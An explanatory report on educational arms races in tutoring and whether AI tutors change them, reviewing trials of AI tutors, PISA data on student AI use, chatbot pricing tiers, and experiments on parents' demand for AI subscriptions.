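The number of private tutoring centers in the United States rose from about 3,000 in 1997 to 10,000 in 2022, according to *Kumon In* (Kim, Goodman and West, 2025). More than half are in areas in the top fifth by income, according to the paper's 2024 version (Kim et al., 2024). In *Kumon Up*, Goodman and Nitkin (2026) found that when the first tutoring-chain center opens in a school district, average math and reading scores across the whole district rise by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Changes in students' rank within the district could not raise its average, so some students must be learning more, or at least getting better at the tests. The gain also costs much less than similar gains from public spending usually do. But nearly half of the families who use tutoring are in the top tenth by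 income, and the gains in math are largest for White and Asian students. American tutoring therefore looks both more productive and more unequal than Korean tutoring.

American parents also compete by spending time on their children. "The Rug Rat Race" (2010), by Garey and Valerie Ramey, argues that parents came to spend more of it because they were competing for places at elite colleges. Hyunjae Kang credits the paper with the first model to explain the increase. Parents' time is harder to measure than tutoring fees, and much of it goes to things other than lessons in the United States, where admissions officers also consider extracurricular activities. An AI tutor could take over homework help without reducing the time parents spend driving their children to sports practice.

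### Whether cheap lectures reduced spending

Korea has already tried cheap teaching on a large scale. The public educational broadcaster EBS offers lessons as an alternative to private tutoring, and Ku and colleagues list public education broadcasts among the government's measures to reduce tutoring. Companies also sell recorded lectures by star teachers, who can reach far more students online than in a classroom.

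Spending rose by half over the past decade, when it should have fallen if these lectures had replaced the academies. Families have not taken up the public lectures in large numbers. The purchase rate of EBS textbooks was 16.4% in 2024 and 18.0% in 2025, though this is an imperfect measure because students can watch a lecture without buying the book. Kim Taek-Hyung concludes that the public alternatives had limited influence and that parents still see private lessons as more reliable. Cheap lectures clearly did not end the race, but they may have slowed it, since spending might have risen even faster without them.

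There is better evidence that families adjust tutoring to what schools provide. Some Korean schools lost more days of in-person teaching than others during the pandemic, and *Mitigating School Closures* (Kang, Kang and Kim, 2025) estimates that ten more lost days raised parents' spending on tutoring by 4% and inequality in test scores within schools by 25%. Families evidently bought some tutoring to replace missed lessons. Better free teaching might therefore displace some tutoring, though probably not the tutoring families buy to keep their children ahead of others who get the same free teaching.

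American schools have used technology to save money on tutoring. In the trial by Bhatt and colleagues, tutoring in larger groups, combined in most places with educational software, cost about $1,200 per student instead of $2,000 and was at least as effective. The lower price did not set off a round of extra buying because the schools decided how much tutoring each student got. Korean parents make that decision themselves, with the cutoff in mind.

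### Where AI differs from a human tutor

AI doesn't change the exams or the number of places. If AI tutors teach as well as human ones, families will seek the 12 percentile points in the table just as they do now.

Price is the most obvious difference. The American programs cost between $1,200 and $4,300 per student a year, while a session with a capable AI tutor can cost a few cents. Nearly half of the children in Korea's poorest income group take no private lessons, and for many of them AI could remove the cost that keeps them out. In the table, that would move students from the second row to the third. An average student without a tutor would rise from the 44th percentile to the 50th, and an average student who already had one would fall from the 56th to the 50th. The contest would be fairer, but the parents of the student who fell would have a new reason to add something, such as a human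 tutor alongside the AI.

AI also removes the shortage of teachers, which Kraft and colleagues list, along with cost, among the obstacles to large programs. But Bhatt and colleagues report that the American schools also struggled to find time for tutoring among the other demands on the school day, and that voluntary sessions after school attracted only a small part of the students who needed them. An academy provides a timetable, a room full of other students working and a teacher who notices when someone is absent. If Korean parents are paying for this structure and supervision, a free AI tutor on a child's phone will not replace it.

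AI may help poorer students more than richer ones among those who will study alone. Hyunjae Kang finds that hours of self-study vary much less with family income than spending on tutoring does, and that the two can partly substitute for each other. In Kang's model, removing parents' spending halves the link between parents' and children's positions in the income ranking, while removing self-study strengthens it by a quarter. An AI tutor costs little more than self-study and gives some of the explanation and feedback that a paid teacher would. If it makes an hour of self-study as useful as an hour at a tutoring academy, hard-working students from poor families lose much of their disadvantage. This assumes that poorer students use AI as effectively as richer ones do.

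Finally, outsiders cannot see AI use. Korean parents can find out which academy a neighbour's child attends, but not how long the child spends with an AI tutor at night. Some may assume that other children use AI heavily and push their own child harder, while others may feel less pressure because they have no one to compare with. But secrecy would not stop the race. In Dongwoo Kim's model, families never observe one another and respond only to the cutoff. Korean consulting firms already publish detailed predictions that come close to each university's actual cutoff, so if AI raised everyone's marks, parents would soon notice that the same number of correct answers no longer won a place at the same university.

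## How much AI tutors raise learning, and for which students

An AI tutor can change who wins a place only if it raises scores. Human tutoring raises them by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) in trials, though by much less in large programs. Most trials of AI tutors have also found gains, ranging from 0.06 to 0.33 SD.

Of five trials, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found the smallest learning gain, among struggling math students in Tennessee. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) found the largest, with an app for revising GCSE science in England. The other three found gains in between. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot in Nigeria for the World Bank. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) tested Google's own chatbot in Sierra Leone.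 In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), teachers designed AI tools for their own courses.

| Where | Students | AI tutor | Comparison group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Struggling math students in 18 middle schools | Khan Academy's Khanmigo, over two school years | Other remedial math, often with software | 0.06 SD a year |
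| Nigeria | First-year senior secondary students in 9 schools | Copilot, in twelve 90-minute sessions after school | No extra sessions | 0.23 SD in English |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools | Gemini, in half of math lessons for eight weeks | Ordinary math lessons | 0.26 SD |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students in applied science and math courses | Tools designed by each instructor, for a term | Similar courses without the tools | 0.26 to 0.32 SD |
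| England | 644 students aged 13 to 15 | Medly, for 30 minutes a week over four weeks | 30 minutes a week of revision of their own choice | 0.33 SD |

Some of these figures are imprecise. The confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, and the one for the universities is about as wide.

Differences between the comparison groups explain part of the spread. The Nigerian students got up to 18 hours of extra English, working in pairs at a computer with a teacher in the room, while the comparison group got none. Some of their gain may come from the extra time rather than from Copilot. In Sierra Leone and England, both groups spent the same time on the subject, so it is easier to credit the AI, or at least the lessons teachers built around it. In Tennessee, many of the comparison students already had other math software, so the AI had less to add.

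The tests differ too. Medly gives students practice questions and marks their written answers against the exam boards' criteria. The final test in that trial used new questions of the same type, so the trial can't show whether students gained marks by learning more biology or by learning what examiners reward. Nearly a third of the students also missed the final test, more of them in the comparison group. The Nigerian result is more convincing evidence of wider learning, because students who had used Copilot did 0.21 SD better in their school's ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had.

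De Simone and colleagues extrapolate too far from six weeks, however, when they project a gain of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full school year. In Tennessee, a full year produced no measurable gain the first time and a gain of 0.08 SD the second, or about 0.14 SD for students who stayed in the remedial program. Those students did use the software much less, for about 11 hours in the second year. The gain per hour was about 0.02 SD in Nigeria, 0.016 SD in Sierra Leone and 0.008 SD in Tennessee. At the Tennessee rate, even 100 hours would raise scores by less than 1 SD, assuming students learn as much in the hundredth hour as in the first.

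The Tennessee program added about $15 per student per year to schools' costs, because they already had staff in the remedial sessions. The human tutoring that Bhatt and colleagues studied produced similar gains but cost $1,200 or more.

### How much of the gain comes from the AI

Khanmigo comes with Khan Academy's ordinary practice problems, which may account for most of the learning gain. Oreopoulos and Low compare their result with an earlier estimate for Khan Academy without AI, which put the gain at 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it best. The gain per hour in Tennessee was between these two figures. The comparison is between separate studies, since no group in the trial had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, but it gives no sign that the AI added much.

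Almost all of the students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of all messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student demanded the answer to a problem they had already got wrong, saying there was no point in doing it again. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but this had no detectable effect on how often students used Khanmigo. Khan Academy's leaders have since conceded that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students, and they have redesigned it to step in without waiting for a question.

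Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 American elementary students. Nearly half of the children working alone never opened the program, although they had time set aside for it. Average use was 2 to 5 minutes a week, compared with the 30 minutes the company recommended.

In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of students completed the 12 hours the researchers asked for, and some classes did more than twice as much. The teacher introduced the topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini and led a discussion afterwards, so using the AI was part of the lesson. A child studying alone at home has only a parent to organise this. But low use in remedial classes is weak evidence about students preparing for a medical school entrance exam, who have much more reason to ask questions. If AI tutors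 mainly help students who already want to work, they will make the most difference near the top of the ranking, where competition for places is fiercest.

A British trial comes closer to measuring the effect of the conversation itself. Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi studied 165 students in five secondary schools for *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Students who got a math question wrong received either a written hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted them and a human tutor checked each one. After a hint, 56.2% of students got the first question on the next topic right, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human and 66.2% after a chat with LearnLM.

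The lead over the hints is clear, but the lead over the human tutors could be due to chance. Its margin of error runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The human tutors also improved LearnLM's work by changing about a quarter of its messages, most often when it kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. Without the tutors, more students might have given up.

The GRE trial by Northcutt and colleagues, in which AI tutors matched human experts, has a similar weakness. It had no group that worked through practice questions without a tutor, so some of the 6-point gain may come from practice. The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which students participated too little, for example by sending fewer than three messages. That is reasonable for measuring how well AI can teach, but many of the Tennessee students would not have met the same participation threshold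 on an ordinary day.

Li and colleagues can't say which tools worked, because the instructors came up with 33 kinds, including coaches that asked questions, simulated clients, and guides to the course website. Use varied in this study too, with one instructor reporting that some students used the tool a lot and the rest used it once. Even so, the results are the best evidence so far that AI can raise learning in real courses, because they come from supervised exams at the end of a full term.

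### When AI lowers scores

Students can also learn less with AI than without it. In a trial in Türkiye, Bastani and colleagues found this after only four sessions among students who had practised math with an ordinary chatbot, but not among those who had used a version set up as a tutor.

The Nigerian students also used an ordinary chatbot, built on the same GPT-4 model, and they learned more than the comparison group. How they used it probably explains the difference. Their teachers gave them an opening prompt for each session that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep them on task. Gallegos likewise concludes from a university experiment that gains come more from guiding how students use an AI assistant than from adopting one.

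The negative findings seem quite compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who write that the two contradict each other. Most of their instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI would give an answer, which is roughly what the safer version in Türkiye did.

When students compete for places, one who relies on an AI assistant and then does badly in the exam leaves a place for someone else. If relying on assistants lowered every student's score equally, nobody's rank would change. The admission cutoff would fall, just as it rises when everyone improves, and the same students would get in knowing less.

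### Which students gain most

Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of initial math skill. At that rate, a student one SD above average gains about 0.45 SD and one who is one SD below gains about 0.06 SD, so the gap between them grows by a fifth in eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* describes this as a common problem with educational technology and says Google wants the opposite.

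In Nigeria, students at every level gained, but those with better earlier results or from wealthier homes gained more. Girls started behind boys but gained more, which narrowed the gap.

The other two school trials found no clear difference between groups, though neither could have detected a modest one. In England the gain was 0.28 SD for pupils who qualified for the Pupil Premium, extra funding that schools receive for disadvantaged pupils, and 0.35 SD for the rest. The margin of error on the difference is so wide that the true gap could exceed the trial's average gain. In Tennessee the differences were small and imprecise, and every student had started below grade level, so the results don't cover strong students.

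There is better evidence that AI tutors favour stronger students than that they favour richer ones. Of these trials, only the Nigerian one found larger gains for better-off students, and it used a rough proxy for family background. Prior skill and family income tend to go together, but they are not the same. If AI helps strong students most, it helps an able child from a poor family pull away from a weaker child from a rich one.

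How students use AI explains some of the advantage. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students Python or game theory for about 100 minutes. A randomly chosen two thirds could use GPT while they studied, and everyone then took an exam without it. The researchers used the chat logs to sort the GPT users by how they had worked with it. Those who tried a problem before asking, checked the AI's answers or corrected its mistakes tended to do better in the exam than students without AI, while those who copied its answers did little better, if at all.

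Students from higher-ranked universities, and students who already knew more, were more likely to use the AI in the productive ways. This difference accounted for 14% to 19% of their advantage on the game theory exam and about 31% on the Python exam. But students chose how to use the AI, so motivation might explain both the careful use and the higher scores. Teaching weaker students to check the AI's answers might therefore help them less than these percentages suggest.

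Checking AI output for errors is also harder for students who don't know the subject. *Verified, not generated* (2026) argues that when students have to screen AI study materials themselves, the materials should help stronger students most, and that weaker students should benefit more when a teacher has done the screening. This disadvantage may shrink as models become more accurate and their output needs less screening. In the Python course, GPT made so few mistakes that the researchers found no students correcting it.

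### Adding a person

Weaker students often need someone to get them to work, so several studies have added a person to the software. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports on 635 students in grades 5 to 8 who practised math with IXL, an adaptive program rather than a chatbot. In the autumn they used it without human tutors. In the spring, university students tutored them by video. The tutors visited students with below-median test scores for about seven minutes a session, while students above the median had to ask for help.

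Among students near the median, growth on a standardised maths test was 61% higher with the human tutors than with the software alone. Students further below the median seemed to gain more from the visits, though this result was just short of statistical significance. The study was not a randomised trial, and other things may have changed between autumn and spring. An earlier study by the same group had a similar result. Adding human tutors raised the state test scores of students one SD below average by 0.15 SD more than the software alone did, but there was no significant gain for students overall.

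Human help did much less in the reading trials by Robinson and colleagues. The helpers, who were after-school staff in one district and older pupils in the other, were asked to encourage the children rather than teach them. They raised use of the program by one to four minutes a week, and reading scores did not improve. Struggling readers were also the least likely to use the program on their own. Encouragement apparently isn't enough when children hardly use the program to begin with.

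Once good AI tutors are free, richer families can still pay an adult to sit with a reluctant child, check the work and insist on another attempt. Parents with free evenings can do this themselves. Among children from poor families who go without this supervision, self-motivated ones would lose least and struggling ones would lose most.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from older AI models. The Nigerian trial used GPT-4 in 2024, and the Sierra Leone trial switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. Northcutt and colleagues tested newer models in the summer of 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both released that September.

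More capable models will not necessarily teach much better. The cheapest model in that trial did as well as the human experts, so greater model ability seems to have added little learning within a one-hour lesson. Students with human tutors still had the highest average gain on the verbal questions, so AI tutors have some room to improve there.

Getting students to use the tutor is probably the larger opportunity. In the quantitative sessions, students sent more messages to tutors that replied faster, and students who sent more messages got more practice problems right and learned more. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that a tutor that speaks, watches the student work and remembers past lessons might engage students who ignore a chat window, but they call this an open question. If it worked, weaker students could gain the most, because they use current tutors least.

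### When everyone has an AI tutor

*Teaching with Gemini* reports a gain of 0.258 SD, which it equates to a student rising from the 50th percentile to the 60th. As with human tutoring, the student rises that far only if competing students don't get the same help. Li and colleagues measured learning with uncurved exam scores because a gain shared by the whole class would not show up in curved ones.

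In their trial and the one in Sierra Leone, whole classes received AI at once and average scores rose, so the students who gained were not simply taking marks from their classmates. At least some of the spending on AI tutors is therefore productive, though this doesn't show how it affects admissions.

A rough calculation suggests that few admissions decisions would change if every applicant had a tutor that favours strong students, because the tutor would widen the gaps in skill between applicants without changing their order. Suppose that an exam score is the sum of skill and luck, that luck varies half as much as skill, and that one applicant in five gets a place. Suppose also that the tutor's effect grows with skill as steeply as it did in Sierra Leone. The chance of a place then rises from 55% to 58% for an applicant one SD above average in skill and falls from 3% to 1.5% for an average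 applicant, even though the average applicant has learned a quarter of an SD more.

Larger shifts could come from some students having a better tutor than others. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 770 students at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with access to the same chatbot. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm also used their chats and code to pick practice problems of suitable difficulty. The others worked through a fixed sequence of problems. The first group scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, which students took in person without AI.

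That moves a student in the middle of the group up about six percentile points among rivals who already have a decent AI tutor. The exam led to a certificate that students could use in college applications, so the advantage has some value. Families might therefore move from competing over who has a tutor to competing over who has the better one. But the improvement in Taipei was software, which a company or government could give to every student once it was written. The advantage would last only as long as the better version stayed expensive or little known.

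The trials also don't measure how families respond. Researchers decide who gets the AI and for how long, and most studies end before parents could notice a rival student's progress and buy more tutoring. Chung and colleagues took 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning from an earlier review. Of these, 31 lasted eight weeks or less, and the typical group had about 36 students. Even the two years in Tennessee provide little evidence of such responses, because students in a remedial math class are not competing for anything.

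A trial that could detect an arms race would give AI tutors to every student in some regions and to none in others, then follow the students for years. It would have to record study hours and spending on human tutors as well as test scores. If families in the regions with AI spent less and their children didn't study longer, the AI would be replacing other tutoring. If test scores, spending and study hours all rose, the families would be in an arms race.

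## Which families use and pay for AI, and how they respond to one another

Outside trials, parents and children decide whether to use an AI tutor, and they can already get a capable one for free. The advantage richer families can buy depends partly on how much better the paid versions are.

### What the paid plans add

OpenAI removed the limit on everyday text conversations for free ChatGPT users in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users can also search the web, ask the model to think longer about a hard question, and upload a limited number of files and images. In some countries they may see ads. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT*).

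Paid plans cost between $8 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

| Plan | Price per month | What a student gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Unlimited text chat, limited uploads |
| Go | $8 | More uploads, longer memory, up to 3 hours a day of conversation with a small voice model |
| Plus | $20 | A stronger chat model, up to 3 hours a day with the full voice model |
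| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Pro, much higher limits on use |

Few students could use much of what the most expensive plans add. In September, OpenAI set the $20 plan's limit at three hours of voice conversation a day, or 21 hours a week, which is more than the 18 hours a week that Korean teenagers study outside school. The $100 plan includes GPT-6 Pro, which the $20 plan lacks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. But judging by Northcutt and colleagues' trial, a stronger model may not teach a teenager much more.

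The free model also seems fairly close to the $20 one in accuracy. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares both with an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with the free model and 68% less common with the paid one, so the free model gave faulty answers about a fifth more often. None of these questions were schoolwork, and the gap could be wider on hard math.

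Families may pay for AI even if it gives only a small advantage, because $20 a month is little compared with the value of a university place. If a family values a place at $50,000, a year of the $20 plan would break even by raising the child's chance of getting one by about half a percentage point. No parent could detect an effect that small, so the decision to pay depends more on belief in the product than on evidence. The waste would be modest, though. In Korea, $20 is about 4% of what the richest families spend on a child's private education each month, and about 15% of what the poorest spend.

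### How much worse a cheap tutor is

Xu (2026), in *FairTutor*, compared GPT-5, a premium model, with Qwen3-8B, a small model that costs less than 1% as much to run, as tutors. Each answered 50 invented student questions in subjects such as math, science and writing. GPT-5 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness, clarity and how well it helped the student reason. GPT-5's answers averaged 4.87 and Qwen3-8B's averaged 4.40, a gap of 0.47. Because GPT-5 had scored its own answers, Xu had a second model, DeepSeek-V4, score both sets again, and the gap fell to 0.28.

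The low-cost model fell furthest behind GPT-5 on helping students reason, scoring 3.64 to GPT-5's 4.64. It tended to act as an assistant when the student needed a tutor. When asked an elementary school question, whether the Sun is a star, a planet or a moon, it gave the answer immediately and added, wrongly, that the Sun does not orbit anything.

But no students took part, so the scores measure the quality of the explanations, not how much anyone learned from them. The comparison also exaggerates the difference between the free and paid AI that families can now choose. Free ChatGPT users currently get a model newer than GPT-5, which served as Xu's premium tutor, rather than Qwen3-8B.

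Better software can also close much of the gap. Xu built a system in which the low-cost model plans its answer, checks it, revises it if necessary, and passes the question to GPT-5 if the answer is still poor. The system sent 18% of the questions to GPT-5 and averaged 4.76, at 28% of the cost of using GPT-5 for everything. Xu has published the code, so a school or a free service could do the same.

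### Which students use AI

Teenagers' use of AI for schoolwork has spread quickly in the United States. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) and found that 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork. In 2024, 26% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), though that figure excludes other chatbots.

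Poorer American teenagers rely on AI for schoolwork more heavily than richer ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*, one in five teenagers in households earning less than $30,000 a year do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The share is similar in households earning up to $75,000, but only 7% in those earning more.

International data suggest the opposite. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in science, reading and math, included questions about AI for the first time in 2025. On average across OECD countries, students who never use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer backgrounds and frequent users from richer ones, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. The OECD suggests that some poorer students lack devices, a stable internet connection or paid AI tools.

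The two surveys may not conflict, because they asked different questions. PISA asked how often students use AI, while Pew asked how much of their schoolwork they do with its help. A student who asks a chatbot to explain one problem every evening uses AI often but does little schoolwork with it. Richer students may therefore use AI more often but do less of their schoolwork with it. The pattern of use in the United States may also differ from that in the average OECD country.

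If so, richer students' advantage lies in how they use AI, and schools may be adding to it. About six in ten students across the OECD said their lessons had included judging the quality of AI-generated information, but poorer students were less likely to say so. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* reported that, among students who use AI daily, those whose teachers regularly set such tasks scored 13 points higher in science.

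That is more than half a year of learning by the OECD's rule of thumb, but the lessons may not be the cause. When the OECD accounted for students' and schools' social background, it found no link on average between these tasks and science scores. Schools that teach students to check AI output probably have other advantages. The unequal teaching is a reason to watch for a gap in know-how, but PISA doesn't show that such a gap has affected scores yet.

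### Why students who use AI score lower

The most widely reported PISA finding was that AI users did worse. Students who never or almost never use AI to draft texts for writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who use it this way every day or almost every day averaged 481. The 28-point gap, which allows for social background, amounts to nearly a year and a half of learning.

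A student who finds writing hard has more reason to ask AI for a draft, so low achievement may lead to AI use as well as result from it. Adjusting for social background doesn't solve this, since children from equally rich families can differ greatly in ability and motivation. Comparing students' scores from before and after they had chatbots might separate the two explanations, but PISA tests each student only once.

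The other results also do not fit a simple pattern in which more AI use means lower scores. Among students who used AI to summarise texts or research new topics, more regular users did better than those who used it once or twice a year, unless they used it nearly every day. After adjusting for background, students who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as students who never did.

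Some of the 28 points may still reflect harm from AI. The Star also mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students in which AI cut the time they spent on homework and raised their homework scores but worsened their exam results. That matches what Bastani and colleagues found in a randomised trial, which is much better evidence of cause than PISA.

So far, PISA does not show richer students pulling ahead. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed between 2022 and 2025, mainly because advantaged students' scores fell. In reading, they fell by 20 points, while disadvantaged students' scores fell by 4, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Advantaged students also lost 8 points in science and 14 in math, while disadvantaged students held steady in science and showed no clear change in math.

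Reading scores peaked around 2012, ten years before ChatGPT. Richer students use AI more often, but PISA data can't separate any effect of AI from whatever was already lowering scores. If admissions exams followed the same pattern, poorer students would have a better chance of winning places without having learned any more.

### What parents would pay when other children use AI

An arms race also requires families to respond to one another. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested this in an online experiment with 993 American parents of teenagers. They offered parents a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, a paid plan from the AI company Anthropic, for their teenager to use. The three months normally cost $60.

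Each parent stated the most money they would give up for the subscription. The researchers picked one parent in every hundred and drew a cash amount at random. If the parent's figure was higher than the cash amount, they got the subscription; otherwise, they got the cash.

Under these rules, parents do best by answering honestly. Suppose a parent values the subscription at $25 but says $45, and the researchers draw $40. The parent then gets a subscription worth $25 to them instead of $40 in cash. If the same parent says $10 and the researchers draw $15, the parent gets $15 in cash instead of the subscription.

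To measure the influence of other families, the researchers asked parents for four figures, one each for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of teenagers in their state used AI tools. Parents knew that only the case closest to the true share would count, and that the researchers would estimate that share from the survey.

Parents were willing to pay $1.83 more for the subscription for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of other teenagers using AI. The average amount they would pay rose from about $17 when 20% of other teenagers used AI to about $28 when 80% did, an increase of more than 60%. The theory of positional arms races predicts this. If parents wanted the subscription only for what it would teach their child, they would have little reason to care how many other children used AI.

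But $28 is still less than half the price. It is about $9 a month, which would cover ChatGPT's Go plan but not Plus or Claude Pro, which cost $20. Pressure from other families makes the average parent want the upgrade more, but not enough to buy it at full price. Some parents would pay full price, and a cheaper plan would attract many more.

### A warning that changed minds but not demand

Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether parents would hold back if they thought AI could harm their child. All parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A random half also read the main warning from Bastani and colleagues' trial, that scores fell by nearly 20% when students later worked without AI.

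The warning changed what parents believed. On average, those who had not read it thought that AI improves students' thinking skills, while those who had read it thought that AI damages them. Yet the two groups were willing to pay almost the same amount for the subscription. The warned parents were willing to pay 36 cents less, with a margin of error from $2.55 less to $1.83 more.

The warning had a much clearer effect on what parents wanted for all students. The researchers asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, so that everyone learned as they used to. Among parents who had read the warning, 57% said yes, compared with 44% of those who had not.

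These answers are consistent with the dilemma of the two families and the medical school place. A parent can think AI is bad for children and still want it for their own child, as long as other children have it. Of 458 parents who favoured a ban but let their teenager use AI, about 20% gave reasons that the researchers classified as social pressure, the most common category. One parent wrote, "I don't want them to fall behind their peers."

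The researchers treat 20% as a lower bound, but their category was broad. It included a parent who thought a teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common now. That parent may just as well have wanted to prepare the child for adult life. The ban question also gave parents no way to allow AI tutors but forbid AI assistants, although the trial described in the warning had found that a tutor version largely avoided the harm.

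A second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada, makes the result about demand look less secure. It was almost the same as the first but left out the sentence about better writing. The warning reduced what parents would pay by about $4, or nearly a fifth, and the reduction grew from about $2 when 20% of teenagers used AI to about $6 when 80% did. If fear of falling behind made parents ignore risks, the warning should have mattered least when AI use was most common.

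Warnings can reduce demand, at least when parents don't see them right after reading about AI's benefits. In practice, parents hear about both the benefits and the warnings from schools, companies and other parents, so the first experiment may be more realistic. In both experiments, other teenagers' use of AI still raised demand, even among parents who had read the warning.

### Whether parents were learning from one another

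Parents might pay more for AI when other children use it simply because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. That would not be an arms race. Bursztyn and colleagues reasoned that if wide use convinced parents that AI was good for children, it should also make them less keen on a ban.

In one study, researchers asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI. Support for a ban was 2 percentage points higher in the 80% group, but with so few parents, the true effect could be anything from an 11-point fall to a 16-point rise.

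In a larger experiment with 674 American parents, researchers told some that about 40% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI, and others that about 80% did. Both figures were real, because the researchers had drawn different samples from their earlier surveys. Parents who saw the higher figure did not rate Claude Pro clearly higher or support a ban clearly less than those who saw the lower one. They also did not put clearly more weight on their child learning to use AI, which counts against the idea that they saw AI's popularity as a sign of what employers will want.

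Given these results, learning from others is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it. Seeing the real figures moved parents' beliefs about other teenagers' use by only 15 points, while the subscription experiment covered a range of 60, so a small effect on perceived quality could have gone unnoticed. Parents could also learn from others that AI is a good way to get ahead and still want a ban, and their answers to a question about bans would not reveal this learning.

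### From stated demand to actual purchases

The parents in these experiments were not typical. They came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and about 95% of the American parents in the main experiment said their teenager used AI tools. In the nationally representative survey by McClain and colleagues about six months later, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots. Families that already use AI may react differently to news that other families do too.

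The researchers also excluded half the people who would otherwise have taken part, because they failed a question about how the cash draw worked. This is sensible, since answers from people who misunderstand the rules mean little. But the remaining parents are probably better than average at following complicated instructions, and they may also be more strategic about their children's education.

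A larger problem is that, for nearly all parents, only the 80% case could have affected what they won, because the true share of teenagers using AI turned out to be above 70% in every region surveyed except South Dakota. Parents did not know this when they answered, and they considered all four cases fairly likely, so they had a reason to take each one seriously. Still, a parent in a state where most teenagers use AI has to imagine one where only 20% do.

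Parents also gave all four answers on one screen, and seeing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in a row may have suggested that their answers should rise too. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that if parents were trying to give the expected answer, support for a ban might have risen or fallen with use, and it did neither. But each parent in that comparison saw only one level of use, so it doesn't show how parents respond to four levels side by side. A better test would show each parent a single level and ask what they would pay.

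The paper gives no results by family income, so it can't show whether richer parents respond more strongly. If every family became willing to pay 60% more, one with a limit of $15 would go up to $24 and one with a limit of $40 would go up to $64. Only the second would buy a $60 subscription. Some families could therefore buy AI while others who were just as anxious did not, though many middle-income families could afford $20 a month if they thought it necessary.

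The experiment did not observe any purchases. Anthropic did not offer gift subscriptions, so winners got a link to the website, instructions for cancelling and $60 that they could spend on anything. Showing that parents buy subscriptions when their children's classmates have them would require sales records for particular schools or neighbourhoods, ideally from before and after AI use spread there.

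Nearly all the teenagers used AI, but the researchers note that the vast majority of participants had access only to the free plan. Most parents had apparently not felt enough pressure to pay $20 a month, even though most teenagers around them were using AI. Since then, free ChatGPT users have gained unlimited text conversations, while Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a shared allowance that could tighten the limits for heavy users of paid plans. Both changes weaken the case for upgrading. Parents who worry about their child falling behind can instead have the child spend longer with the free version.

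## What grades measure when AI can do the work, and how assessment is changing

An AI assistant can raise a student's grade wherever teachers mark work they didn't see the student do. But once every student has an assistant, a good grade becomes weak evidence of ability, and the people who choose between candidates start to look for other evidence.

### Two students and one essay

Suppose Ana writes essays that deserve 90 marks out of 100 and Ben writes essays that deserve 70. Marking is imperfect, so their actual marks vary around those figures with a standard deviation of 5. An A requires at least 85 marks. Ana gets an A 84% of the time and Ben almost never does, so a university can be nearly certain that an applicant with an A is a student like Ana.

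Then both of them get an AI assistant that writes essays worth 88. Ben hands in the assistant's essay unchanged, while Ana improves hers to 92. Ana now gets an A 92% of the time and Ben 73%. If half the applicants are like Ana and half are like Ben, an applicant with an A has a 56% chance of being like Ana, compared with the 50% the university would have guessed without seeing any grades.

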